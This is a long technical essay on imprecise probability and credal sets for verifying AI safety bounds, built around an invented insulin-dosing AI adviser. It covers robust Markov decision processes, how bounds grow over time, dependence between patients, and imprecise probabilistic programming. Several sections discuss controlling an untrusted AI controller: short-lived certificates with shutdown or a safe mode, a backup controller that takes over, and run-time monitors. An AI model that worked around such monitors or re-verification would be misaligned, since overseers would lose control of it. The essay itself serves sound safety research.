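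Hofman and colleagues apply this idea to large machine-learning models, for which training many versions would take too much computation. They take one trained classifier and raise or lower its score for one answer until the likelihood of the training data falls to α times its original value. The answer's probabilities at these two extremes are the ends of its interval. Because this needs no retraining, they could use it on CLIP, a model that links images to text, and TabPFN, a model for tables of data.

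Researchers judge a credal predictor by its coverage, which is how often the set contains the true distribution, and by how narrow its intervals are. Raising α makes the sets narrower and usually reduces coverage. Because coverage is averaged over inputs, a method with 95% coverage could still be wrong about the same unusual patients every time, and a safety proof for one of those patients would rest on a false assumption. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) notes that earlier credal predictors in deep learning all assume precise training labels. A patient's diary may not provide such labels, because it may not make clear whether the patient followed the advice.

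Conformal prediction starts from a weaker assumption. It requires only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions*, describe how it leads to a credal set, building on work by Leonardo Cella and Ryan Martin. For the insulin user, it would go like this:

1. Record the lowest blood sugar reading on each of n days.
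2. Choose a score for how strange a reading is. Here, lower readings count as stranger.
3. For each possible reading y tomorrow, add y to the records and calculate π(y), the share of the n + 1 readings that are at least as strange as y.
4. Define the upper probability of any event as the largest π(y) among the readings in it. The credal set contains every distribution that stays within these upper probabilities.

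The last step requires some reading to have π(y) = 1, a condition called consonance. It is met here because any reading at least as high as the highest on record has π(y) = 1. Caprio and colleagues prove that the region that has high enough probability under every distribution in this credal set is the usual conformal prediction region, with the same guarantee.

With this score, if k of the n days had a severe episode, the upper probability of one tomorrow is (k + 1)/(n + 1). A new reading counts as at least as strange as itself, so π(y) is never below 1/(n + 1). A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires at least 9,999 days without a severe episode, which is more than 27 years for one patient. The patient's age, habits and equipment would change in that time, so the days would hardly be exchangeable. Pooling many patients gives enough days, but the bound then describes a day drawn at random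 from the whole group.

A subtler problem is that the conformal guarantee averages over all the records that might have been collected, so it can fail for a particular set of records. If the true daily probability of an episode is 0.0002, twice the limit, and the days are independent, there is about a 14% chance that 9,999 days pass without an episode. When that happens, the upper probability is exactly 0.0001 and the AI passes, although the credal set doesn't contain the true distribution.

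*Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) instead calibrates the set so that it contains the true distribution with high probability. The software library *probly* (2026) includes a version of this method. It compares a model's predictions with known true distributions, finds a distance that covers a chosen share of the errors, and uses that distance as the radius of a total variation ball, which makes the radius defensible. However, true distributions are hard to get. For photographs, researchers can ask many people to label the same picture and count the answers, but a patient lives through each day only once, so there are no repeated outcomes to count.

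### What the records can't settle

Some facts are missing from the records no matter how many there are. Suppose a health service wants to know whether an AI adviser changes a patient's chance of a severe episode within a year. In this invented example, 60% of its patients used the adviser, and 10% of these had an episode. Of the 40% who didn't use it, 20% had one. Episodes were half as common among users, which may be because the adviser reduces the risk or because more careful patients chose to use it.

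The economist Charles Manski showed in 1990 what the service can conclude without assuming anything about who chose the adviser or why. His approach, called partial identification, keeps every distribution that agrees with the records and reports the range of answers they give. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) sets out the derivation. If everyone had used the adviser, the probability of an episode would be

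0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × (unknown)

The non-users' episode rate with the adviser is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1, so the probability of an episode if everyone had used the adviser lies between 0.06 and 0.46. If nobody had used it, the probability would be 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × (the users' unknown episode rate without the adviser), which lies between 0.08 and 0.68. The adviser's effect is the first probability minus the second, so it lies between 0.06 − 0.68 = −0.62 and 0.46 − 0.08 = 0.38.

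This interval has width 1, as it would for any records of a yes-or-no outcome. The first unknown adds the share of non-users to the width, the second adds the share of users, and the two shares sum to 1. The interval also always includes zero, because the records never rule out that every patient would have had the same outcome with or without the adviser. The service can't learn from these bounds whether the adviser helps or harms.

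The records still halve the range of possible effects, since the service previously knew only that the effect was between −1 and 1. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls such bounds informative for this reason, while *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says they are not informative but are better than what was known beforehand. However, the bounds don't help the service make its decision.

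To do better, the service has to assume something:

| Assumption | Effect on the probability of an episode |
|---|---|
| None | −0.62 to 0.38 |
| The adviser never causes an episode | −0.62 to 0 |
| Users were no more prone to episodes than non-users, with or without the adviser | −0.10 to 0.38 |
| Both of the above | −0.10 to 0 |
| Chance alone decided who used the adviser | −0.10 |

Every row uses the same records and mathematics, so the assumptions alone reduce the width from 1 to 0.1 and then to 0. In all the constructions above, a bound is narrow when somebody has assumed a small ε, a short radius, a bell-shaped distribution or a complete list of behaviours, because a credal set can't supply knowledge the modellers don't have. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one shrinks the bounds. That would be a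 good rule for safety cases too, since a regulator could see which assumption the certificate depends on.

A randomised trial makes the last row of the table true by design and is usually the best evidence medicine has, but it wouldn't settle Dalrymple's sample specification, which limits the chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed without the AI. Suppose a trial finds episodes in 10% of patients with the adviser and 20% of those without it. The adviser may have prevented half of the episodes that would otherwise have happened and caused none. Or it may have prevented all of them and caused every episode found in the patients who had it. Both possibilities fit the trial, so the probability that the specification limits could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. Assuming that the adviser never causes an episode would bring it down to 0, but that is what the developers were supposed to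 prove.

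## How does a worst-case bound change as the time horizon grows?

The insulin calculation covered one day, but a patient might use the adviser for years. Suppose the probability of a severe episode is at most u on every day. The probability of getting through n days without one is then at least (1 − u)^n, so the probability of at least one episode is at most

1 − (1 − u)^n

The same formula turns the lowest daily probability into a lower bound. With the daily bounds of 0.00105 and 0.0178, it gives:

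| Days of use | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00105 | 0.0178 |
| 2 | 0.0021 | 0.035 |
| 30 | 0.031 | 0.417 |
| 168 | 0.162 | 0.951 |
| 365 | 0.318 | 0.999 |
| 3,650 | 0.978 | 1.000 |

The adviser meets a 2% limit over one day, but the verifier can't certify that it meets the same limit over two. Over a year, the patient has at least a 31.8% chance of an episode, so the verifier can rule out any lower limit, but it can't tell whether the adviser meets a limit between 32% and 99.9%. The interval between the lowest and highest probabilities is widest at about 168 days and then narrows, because the probability of an episode approaches 1 even in the best case. If the lowest daily probability were zero, as it would be for a failure that might be impossible, the interval would keep widening towards 0 to 1.

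Strict limits over long periods therefore require extremely small daily bounds. Keeping the yearly probability below 1 in 10,000 would require a daily upper probability below about 1 in 3.65 million.

Some of this deterioration comes from how the specification measures harm. If it limited the expected number of episodes instead of the chance of having any, the yearly interval would run from 0.38 to 6.5, and the upper figure would still be 17 times the lower, as on the first day. An expected count suits harms that people recover from, but not deaths or irreversible accidents.

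The figures in the table assume that the daily bounds hold every day, whatever happened earlier. The days needn't be independent. A patient who skips a meal today may be more likely to skip one tomorrow, as long as tomorrow's probability of an episode stays within the range. The assumption fails if the risk can build up, for instance if several bad nights in a row push the daily probability above 0.0178. To cover such cases, the model has to track the patient's condition.

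### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard model of decisions made step by step. It has a list of states, a list of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. That distribution depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything in the past that still matters. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys a version that replaces each distribution with a set of distributions. The most common kind, the interval Markov decision process, has a lowest and a highest probability for every transition.

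To find the worst case over many steps, the verifier works backwards from the end. Let V_k(s) be the worst-case probability of harm within k steps, starting from state s, and let K(s, a) be the set of distributions for action a in that state. In harmful states V_k(s) is always 1. In all other states V_0(s) = 0 and

V_k(s) = min over a of [ max over P in K(s, a) of Σ P(s') V_{k−1}(s') ]

This is the robust Bellman recursion, in the form that *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) uses for the probability of reaching a chosen set of states. At each step, the AI picks an action. An imaginary opponent, called "nature" in the literature, sees the action and picks the most harmful distribution in the set. The next state is then drawn at random from that distribution. If the AI's policy is fixed, the verifier drops the minimum over actions and uses the policy's own action.

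The worst-case bound can depend on whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing. Suilen and colleagues give an example in which one unknown number governs the results of two different actions. Nature can hold the agent's expected reward down to 55 if it sees the action before choosing the number, but only to 75 if it must choose without seeing it. For the insulin adviser, the more cautious assumption, that nature sees the action first, is also the realistic one, since patients see the advice before they decide what to do with it.

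Here is a two-day calculation for a fixed policy, again with invented numbers. The patient begins in a stable condition, and the next day's state has these ranges:

- stable, between 0.7 and 0.95
- unsettled (ill, say, or short of sleep), between 0.05 and 0.2
- severe episode, between 0.00105 and 0.0178

From the unsettled condition, an episode has probability at most 0.06. The one-day values are therefore 0.0178 for a stable patient and 0.06 for an unsettled one. For the two-day value, the verifier starts with each next state at its lowest probability, which leaves 0.24895 to hand out. It gives as much as possible to the worst state, then to the next worst. The episode gets its full 0.0178, "unsettled" gets its full 0.2, and "stable" gets the remaining 0.7822:

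V_2(stable) = 0.0178 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.06 + 0.7822 × 0.0178 ≈ 0.0437

The simple formula, which treats every day like the first, gives 0.0353. It omits the risk that an unsettled patient carries into the second day, which accounts for the difference.

### What the calculation costs

A bound for 365 days takes 365 passes through the model. The rule in the example finds nature's choice, the worst corner of the set, by sorting the next states once, without listing the other corners. This saves a lot of computation because a set built from intervals can have an enormous number of corners. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula by which a set over 21 next states can have nearly four million.

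Checking a given policy seems easier than finding the best one. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies discounted rewards, where later steps count for less, and sets described by linear inequalities. When each state and action has its own separate set, computing the worst-case value of a fixed policy takes at most polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time method exists for deciding if any policy reaches a required value. Such a method would also solve parity games, a class of infinite two-player games whose difficulty has been an open question for decades.

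According to *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025), computing an optimal policy for a given horizon is EXPTIME-complete even when the probabilities are known exactly, so in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the size of the input. A short input can require a great many passes because a horizon of a million steps takes only seven digits to write down. A medical adviser that needs 365 passes is still feasible. In guaranteed safe AI, an untrusted AI can also search for the policy, so the verifier only has to check it.

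The size of the model is a more serious limit. Mathiesen and colleagues tested their software on 35 interval models, the largest with tens of millions of transitions. A 200-step calculation on that model took 30 seconds on a graphics card and 372 seconds on an ordinary processor, while PRISM, an established verification tool, needed 1,235 seconds. Bahmani and colleagues handled models of a drone and a space shuttle with 787 to 7,200 states and about 0.5 to 15 million transitions, using eight processors and 64 GB of memory. A patient described by five quantities, each at ten levels, already has 100,000 states. If any state could follow any other, each action would need ten billion transitions. (Several interacting people multiply the states again.)

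Bahmani and colleagues also checked requirements with no time limit, such as reaching a target infinitely often. Their fast methods need every transition either to be impossible or to have some positive minimum probability. If a sick patient has at least a 1% chance of recovering each day, recovery is certain in the long run. But if the range begins at zero, nature can keep the chance at zero every day, and the patient never recovers. Ranges that begin at zero therefore turn the problem into a harder kind of game.

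They point out that models learned from data satisfy the condition naturally, because every recorded transition gets a positive probability. This is only partly helpful for safety, because a failure that has never happened isn't in the records, and the natural range for its probability begins at zero. Over a fixed number of days this isn't a problem, since the recursion works with ranges that begin at zero.

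### Choosing the worst case afresh

The recursion lets nature choose again at every state and step. This assumption, called rectangularity, can make a bound much looser.

Suppose the adviser raises the dose after any day the patient skips an injection. The patient is in danger if they skip one day and take the full raised dose the next. Each day the patient skips with probability p, and we know only that p lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

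If the patient's probability p of skipping is the same on both days, the probability of "skip, then take" is p × (1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. If p may change overnight, the worst case is a patient who skips with probability 0.9 on the first day and 0.1 on the second, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The ratio between the two bounds grows with time. The probability of repeating the pattern five times in ten days is at most about 0.001 with a constant p and about 0.35 with a changing one.

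Rectangularity made no difference to the table at the start of this section. The most dangerous patient there departs from the advice with probability 0.3 and has the highest risk of an episode every day, so letting nature switch between days doesn't make the worst case any worse. Suilen and colleagues report a more general result, due to Iyengar. When each state and action has its own separate set, and choices depend only on the current state, it doesn't matter whether nature must repeat its earlier choice on returning to a state. The skipped injection is different because the state has to record whether the patient skipped yesterday. The two days therefore begin in different states, and keeping p constant links those states' sets.

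The right bound depends on what p describes. Patients' habits change with weekends, illness and mood, and a record of average behaviour over several months doesn't rule out p being 0.9 one day and 0.1 the next. For habits, 0.81 is therefore the right bound, and 0.25 would be unsound. (A patient may also change because of the AI, which raises further problems.) If the unknown quantity were instead something like a gene that affects how the body clears a drug, it would be the same on both days. The 0.81 bound would still be sound, but looser than necessary, because it allows for a change between days that can't happen.

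In an intermediate case, where p can move by at most 0.05 overnight, the upper probability is about 0.276, not much more than the figure for a constant p. For a fixed policy, the verifier can model this case by adding the patient's current p to the state and limiting how far it moves. This makes the model larger, with ten times as many states if p has ten levels.

Without some such device, the worst case is hard to compute when sets link different states. Suilen and colleagues summarise results by Wiesemann and others for convex sets. Computing the worst case for a given policy takes polynomial time if the sets for different states are separate, but is NP-hard in general if they are linked, so no known method is fast on every linked model. The best policy may also have to remember the whole history and choose at random. Pérez describes the same trade-off, in which restricting nature's choices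 makes the value less conservative but the problem harder to solve.

A finite list of patient types avoids part of the difficulty. If each type is a complete model that stays the same throughout, the verifier can run an ordinary calculation for each type and keep the worst answer. But the list has to be fuller than it would be for a single day. Over one day, a patient halfway between two types can't be worse than both, but over two days they can be. For example, patients who skip with a constant probability of 0.1 or 0.9 each have a 0.09 chance of "skip, then take", while a patient at 0.5 has a 0.25 chance. If that sequence is the harmful one, a list containing only the two extremes would miss the most dangerous patient.

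### Errors in the model also add up

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for model error by claiming only that a proved specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound also shrinks with time. If ε is 0.001 per day and n is the number of days, the bound is 0.97 over 30 days and 0.69 over a year. To reach 99.99% over a year, ε would have to be below about 1 in 3.65 million, the same figure as before.

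Dalrymple and colleagues offer the formula as "a very simple example". It requires a fixed number of steps and a single ε large enough for every step. The second condition is doubtful if the model becomes less accurate over time, as it might when a patient's body changes after the developers have collected their data. An ε estimated in the first month could then be too small for the twelfth.

The formula can also be far too pessimistic, because errors about a person tend to persist. A model that is wrong about a patient's metabolism on Monday will probably be wrong about it on Tuesday. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong about this patient from the start, and otherwise it is right throughout. It then has a 95% chance of being right for the whole year, but the formula with ε = 0.05 gives a chance of less than 1 in 100 million. For errors of this kind, a single allowance for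 the whole deployment makes more sense than a daily one.

### Short horizons and re-verification

One response is to certify the AI only for a short period. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the system should shut down or move to a safe mode if the verifier hasn't approved it again by the end of that period. Safety is also easier to verify over short periods. Critics had objected that guarantees over short periods would be too impractical to be useful. Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that even these guarantees could help a lot, and that the best length depends on the context, because shorter periods leave less time to verify the next policy.

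Renewing a certificate every month doesn't by itself reduce the total risk. If each monthly certificate has an upper bound of about 0.42 and every renewal uses the same ranges, the upper bound for the year is still about 0.999. The yearly bound falls only if the verifier learns something at each renewal and can act on it.

In the two-day example, suppose a nurse checks on the patient each morning and takes over the dosing whenever the patient is unsettled. If the nurse lowers the probability of an episode on those days from 0.06 to 0.005, an unsettled patient is safer than a stable one, so the worst case has the patient stable as often as the ranges allow. The two-day bound falls from 0.0437 to 0.0346. Nearly all of the remaining probability comes from episodes that strike a stable patient without warning, which a morning check can't prevent. Re-verification therefore works best against dangers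 that develop slowly enough for somebody to notice them.

It also needs a safe way to stop. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can simply disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving, and a person with diabetes can't just go without insulin when a certificate expires.

### A backup controller

The black-box simplex architecture, which Ammann describes, gives a system a safe way to stop. An advanced controller, which may be an AI that nobody understands, runs alongside a simpler and more conservative baseline controller. A verifier checks at least two steps ahead that the system stays recoverable, meaning that the baseline controller could still bring it back to safety. If two more steps under the advanced controller would make the system unrecoverable, the baseline controller takes over at the next step. The verifier therefore doesn't have to prove that the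 advanced controller will be safe forever.

This gives long-term safety from short checks, because each one ensures that the baseline controller will still work as a backup when it is needed. The long-term proof now has to show that the baseline controller is safe from every recoverable state for as long as the danger lasts. That should be easier to prove, since engineers can choose a simple baseline.

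It may still be hard to establish which states are recoverable when an AI doses insulin. If an automatic pump follows the AI's doses, a baseline controller could stop the pump and sound an alarm. But insulin already in the body keeps working for hours, so the patient may also have to eat some sugar. Whether a state is recoverable then depends on how likely the patient is to hear the alarm and respond. The engineers have replaced a question about the AI with one about the patient, though the new question may be narrower and easier to study.

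The architecture prevents risk from accumulating only if every outcome in the model leaves the system recoverable. If each check leaves a probability δ of an unrecoverable state, the upper bound over n checks is again 1 − (1 − δ)^n. A system checked every five minutes is checked 105,120 times a year, so a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 would require δ to be below about 1 in a billion.

Such a system needs a run-time monitor to decide when to switch. Blood sugar is relatively easy to monitor, because a falling level shows up while there may still be time to act. Signs that the world model is wrong can take far longer to appear. For example, the patient's departures from the advice could go unnoticed for two months.

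A more sensitive monitor would shorten the delay but produce more false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm is 1% each day and the days are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 97%. False alarms may be acceptable if the baseline controller is only less convenient. If the baseline controller also controls blood sugar less well, every needless switch adds some risk that the yearly bound has to include.

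## What happens to the bounds when uncertain components are combined?

A health service would give the insulin adviser to many patients, and a specification might limit the harm across all of them. Suppose the verifier has a credal set for each of 100 patients, and each set puts the daily probability of a severe episode between 0.00105 and 0.0178. These 100 sets don't determine the probability that at least one patient has an episode today. That probability also depends on whether different patients tend to have episodes on the same days, and a set for one patient contains no information about this.

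### Unknown dependence

Suppose two patients each have a daily episode probability of exactly 0.0178. The probability that at least one of them has an episode today is 0.0178 if their episodes always fall on the same days, and 0.0356 if they never do. Each patient's own records would look the same in both cases.

The Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, give the full range when nothing is known about the dependence. For events A_1 to A_n,

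max P_low(A_i) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min { 1, sum of the P_up(A_i) }

and the probability that all of them happen is at most the smallest P_up(A_i).

For 100 patients the sum is 1.78, so the upper probability of at least one episode is 1. The probability can reach this bound if exactly one of the 100 patients, picked at random, has an episode each day. Each patient's daily probability is then 0.01, which is inside the range, yet somebody is harmed every day. There is no reason to expect real patients' episodes to be coordinated like this, but the separate sets don't rule it out.

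If the patients are independent, the upper probability is 1 − (1 − 0.0178)^100, or about 0.83. The assumption matters far more for larger accidents:

| Harm on one day | Upper value, unknown dependence | Upper value, independence |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 100 patients | 1 | 0.83 |
| At least 10 | 0.178 | 0.000013 |
| All 100 | 0.0178 | about 10^−175 |
| Expected number of episodes | 1.78 | 1.78 |

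The last row is the same in both columns because expected values add regardless of dependence. A specification that limits the expected number of episodes therefore avoids the problem, but it treats one day with 100 episodes the same as 100 days with one episode each, which a hospital would not consider equivalent.

Independence is hard to defend when every patient takes advice from the same AI, because a faulty software update could harm all of them on one day. Shared causes cluster episodes, making a day with at least one episode less likely than under independence but a day with ten or more much more likely. The modellers can include such a cause as a separate component. Suppose a faulty update has probability at most 0.001 a day and harms everybody, and that the patients are otherwise independent. The upper probability of ten or more episodes in a day is then about 0.001, which is far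 below 0.178 but almost 80 times the figure for full independence. The result is sound only if the modellers have thought of every important shared cause.

### Strong independence and epistemic irrelevance

For a single distribution, two events are independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Credal sets allow more than one definition of independence. Under strong independence, the joint set contains every product of a distribution from the first component's set with one from the second's, plus the weighted averages of these products. Under epistemic irrelevance, learning what one component did leaves the credal set for the other unchanged. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) defends this second definition, arguing that when a set represents the uncertainty, independence should be defined for sets and not for their individual members.

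Suppose two relatives might each give a patient the evening injection without telling the other. The patient is harmed if both inject or if neither does. Each relative injects with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

- **Strong independence.** Each relative has one probability, whatever the other does. If both have 0.6, the probability of harm is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The lowest possible value is 0.48.
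- **Epistemic irrelevance.** The second relative's probability may depend on what the first did, as long as it stays within the range. In the worst case, the second injects with probability 0.6 if the first has injected, and with probability 0.4 if not. The probability of harm is then 0.6. The lowest value is 0.4.
- **Unknown dependence.** The relatives might always do the same thing or always do the opposite, so the bounds are 0 and 1.

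*Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) explains that strong independence implies epistemic irrelevance, but not the other way round. The first component can also be irrelevant to the second without the second being irrelevant to the first. "Epistemic independence" requires irrelevance in both directions, but this added requirement happens not to change the figures for the two relatives.

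Strong independence is reasonable if the relatives can't influence each other and nothing else affects them both, but not if the second relative might notice a used needle in the bin. Irrelevance might fail too, because someone who sees the needle would probably not inject, and a probability of injecting near zero is outside the range.

Irrelevance is enough to give the bound of 0.83 for the 100 patients. In the worst case, each patient's probability is 0.0178 regardless of what happens to the others, so letting the probabilities depend on other patients' outcomes does not make the bound worse. For the same reason, the formula for many days of use did not require the days to be independent.

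Epistemic independence, the weaker assumption, can require much more computation. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) reports that in one example network, the largest joint set consistent with epistemic independence has more than six million corners.

### Are crowds easier to model than individuals?

Ammann's view that guaranteed safe AI suits cases where individual behaviour averages out has an obvious basis in the law of large numbers. In its ordinary form, the law says that the average of many independent draws from one distribution approaches that distribution's mean. For a credal set, which has lower and upper expectations instead of a single mean, the corresponding law, due to Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci in *A strong law of large numbers for capacities*, is that with lower probability 1

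E_low(X) ≤ lim inf (average) ≤ lim sup (average) ≤ E_up(X)

Here lim inf and lim sup are the lowest and highest levels the average keeps returning to. Under every distribution in the set, the average ends up between the two means, but it may drift between them forever.

*Law of Large Numbers and Central Limit Theorem under Nonlinear Expectations* (Peng, 2006) proves a related law for "sublinear expectations", which behave like upper expectations. As more terms are averaged, the upper expectation of a loss that depends on the average approaches the largest loss at any point between the lower and upper means. Averaging therefore gives no reason to expect the average to fall near the middle of that interval rather than near its ends.

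Mathematicians are still working out which conditions these laws need. According to *The law of large numbers for non-additive capacities without continuity* (2026), an earlier theorem of Marinacci's assumed that lower probabilities satisfy

P_low(A or B) + P_low(A and B) ≥ P_low(A) + P_low(B)

but its proof also relied on a stronger condition. The 2026 paper proves a law from the weaker condition and drops a continuity assumption as well. *Ergodic Theorems for Lower Probabilities* (2015) has a version for stationary sequences, in which the lower probability of any pattern is the same whenever the pattern starts. This would suit a patient whose habits are stable better than one whose illness is getting worse.

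If a million independent patients use the adviser, the number of episodes a day will be between about 1,050 and 17,800 (roughly 0.1% to 1.8% of patients), give or take a few hundred. If the service wants to keep the share of patients with an episode below 2%, the upper probability of reaching that limit on a given day falls from about 0.53 with 100 patients to practically zero with a million. But a limit of 0.5% lies inside the interval, so no number of patients will settle whether the service meets it.

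Even the first benefit disappears if the dependence between patients is unknown. The upper probability that at least 2% of them have an episode is then 0.0178/0.02 = 0.89, whether there are 100 patients or a million.

So a crowd is easier to model than an individual if the modellers have accounted for the shared causes and know the average behaviour more precisely than any one person's. Electricity demand probably meets both conditions fairly well, but a large group of people using the same AI may meet neither.

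### Why the order of chance and choice matters

So far the calculations have joined components by hand. A modelling language would have to join them automatically, including components written independently by different teams. One framework Dalrymple considered for this is the "convex powerset of distributions", which computer scientists use for programs that mix chance with nondeterminism. For a given list of outcomes, it contains every credal set over those outcomes. It comes with a rule for running one step after another, and a construction with such a rule is called a monad.

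Suppose the first step has a credal set over intermediate outcomes, and the second step has a credal set for each of those outcomes. An overall distribution comes from choosing one distribution from the first set, choosing one from the second step's set separately for each intermediate outcome, and averaging the second-step distributions using the first distribution as weights. The combined credal set consists of every distribution that can be formed this way. Rectangularity gives nature the same freedom to choose separately in a robust Markov decision process.

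The bounds can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin, an adversary names heads or tails, and harm occurs if the two match. If the adversary has to name a side before the toss, the probability of harm is exactly 1/2, whichever side it names. If the adversary can look at the coin first, it can make harm certain or impossible, so the bounds are 0 and 1, which rule nothing out. Mathematicians describe this dependence on order by saying that the monad is not commutative.

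The order in which models are combined sometimes reflects the real order of events. If an AI chooses at random between two messages, the patient reads the message before deciding what to do, so the patient's choice should come after the random draw. But suppose one team models patients in Leeds and another models patients in Bristol, and each model contains both an open choice and some randomness. If the Leeds model runs first, the Bristol patients' choices can depend on random events in Leeds, and vice versa if the Bristol model runs first. Neither order correctly describes two unrelated groups, and both can give looser bounds than necessary. The bound may also depend on which model is listed first, an arbitrary choice that shouldn't affect a safety certificate.

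According to an appendix to Dalrymple's thesis, participants at the Safeguarded AI programme's first workshop, in December 2023, considered non-commutativity "very inconvenient for probabilistic programming" and suggested that giving names to the unknowns might solve the problem.

### Processes that may stop

A model may also need to represent a process that stops without a result, such as a program that crashes. *Combining Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination* (Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli, 2020) examines ways to add this possibility to convex sets of distributions. The simplest way obeys a "black-hole" rule, under which a process with any chance of stopping is equivalent to one that certainly stops. An insulin pump with a 1% chance of crashing would then be equivalent to one that always crashes. The paper also describes a monad without this rule. Dalrymple lists that monad among his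 candidates, next to a very similar structure from infra-Bayesianism.

That monad also satisfies a rule that an open choice between a process and stopping is equivalent to the process alone. In effect, every credal set already includes the possibility that the process stops at once. This doesn't weaken an upper limit on the probability of a harmful result. But it makes the lower probability of any good result zero, so the model can't guarantee that a patient will receive a dose. If stopping is dangerous, as it could be for a pump, the modellers would have to list it as an ordinary outcome.

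### Naming the unknowns

In research partly funded by the programme, Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) worked out the idea of naming in *Compositional imprecise probability*. They wanted a language in which steps that don't use each other's results can swap places. They also wanted the usual rules for "if ... then ... else" to hold, so that a step found in both branches can move in front of the "if".

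Liell-Cock and Staton then compared two games that both start with a fair coin flip. After heads, a draw from an urn of unknown composition decides between red and green. After tails, a draw decides between red and blue. In the first game, the same draw is used for both branches, so green and blue must be equally probable. In the second, each branch has its own urn, so green could have probability 1/2 and blue 0. They prove that any language with both properties must treat these games as identical unless it records which draw is which.

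Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by giving every unknown choice a name. Choices with the same name have the same unknown answer, and choices with different names are separate. Components with no names in common can then be joined in either order with the same result. The bounds are never wider than those of the convex powerset, and some are narrower. They also prove that the names are indispensable, in the sense that a language that treated any more programs as equal would lose one of the properties or equate programs with different credal sets. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025) later gave a variant of the system a graphical notation.

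A named choice can't depend on chance events unless the modeller specifies that it does. If a patient reads one of two random messages, the model needs a separate name for the response to each. With a single name, the model would give a probability of harm of 1/2 in the coin game, when the true probability could be 1. The narrower bounds are therefore safe only if the names correctly describe who can react to what. Interactive systems would also need a great many names. A patient's response to twenty yes-or-no messages could differ for each of more than a million possible sequences.

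*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) turns the theory into a working programming language called IMP. If a modeller joins two components that use the same name, the compiler rejects the program until one is renamed, so that two unknowns can't be linked by accident. In one example, a robot has to make two moves to reach its goal, and each succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. If each move has its own name, the probability of reaching the goal after two moves is between 0.36 and 0.81.

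IMP offers three ways to find the bounds. The exact method tries both extremes of every unknown, which takes 2^k calculations for k unknowns. A more complicated robot with four unknowns needs 16, but 100 patients with one unknown each need about 10^30. No fast method is likely to work in every case, because the general problem is #P-hard, a class that includes some very difficult counting problems. The second method searches for the worst case by gradient descent. It is faster but can miss the worst case, so it can reveal a danger but not prove safety. On enlarged versions of the Ellsberg urn, it remained accurate with up to nine colours.

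The third method carries intervals through the calculation in a single pass. Its bounds are always sound, but they can be too wide because the method may treat repeated uses of the same unknown as separate unknowns. In the game where both branches use the same draw, a bet that wins 10 on green and loses 10 on blue has an expected value of 0, but this method gives a range from −5 to 5.

The theory covers only credal sets with a finite number of corners. This excludes the earlier example of a patient who skips injections with the same unknown probability every day, because the credal set for two such days has infinitely many corners. Using one name to choose between the two extreme probabilities would leave out the most dangerous patient, whose probability lies between them. Using a separate name for each day is sound, but it gives a looser bound because it allows the probability to change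 from day to day.

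## Does more data narrow a credal set?

The calculations so far kept every credal set fixed, but a deployed adviser produces new records each day. As these records accumulate, a wide set sometimes shrinks at a predictable rate. In other cases, its bounds stay the same or even widen.

### Updating each distribution

The standard method, which Walley named the generalised Bayes rule, applies Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in the set. After an observation E, each P in K becomes the conditional distribution P(· | E), and the upper probability of harm becomes

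P_up(H | E) = max { P(H | E) : P in K }

The lower probability is the corresponding minimum. The rule needs every member to give E a positive probability.

Suppose a patient is either careful and departs from medical advice on 5% of days, or careless and departs on 30%. Doctors put the probability that a new patient is careless between 0.2 and 0.8. The patient then departs once in the first 20 days, which is about 55 times as likely for a careful patient as for a careless one. Updating both ends of the range gives a probability of carelessness between 0.0045 and 0.068. The range for the probability of a departure the next day narrows from 0.10–0.25 before any data to 0.051–0.067.

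Here the data had the effect the developers hoped for. But the rule never removes a member for predicting the records badly. A distribution that gave the observed records a probability of one in a billion stays in the set and is treated the same as one that gave them a probability of one half.

### How many harmless trials does a strict limit need?

In 1996 Walley proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model for cases where modellers have counts of outcomes and almost no prior knowledge. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, each prior in the set carries the weight of s imaginary earlier trials. The priors differ only in the share t of those trials that ended in harm, which can be anything between 0 and 1. After n harmful events in N real trials, the prior with share t gives the next trial a probability of harm of (n + st)/(N + s). Letting t vary gives the bounds

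P_low = n/(N + s)

P_up = (n + s)/(N + s)

With no data, the interval runs from 0 to 1. After N trials its width is s/(N + s), whatever the outcomes were. Walley favoured values of s between 1 and 2.

With s = 2 and no harm in 300 trials, the upper probability is 2/302, or about 0.0066. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 19,998 trials without harm, and each harmful event adds 10,000 trials to that number.

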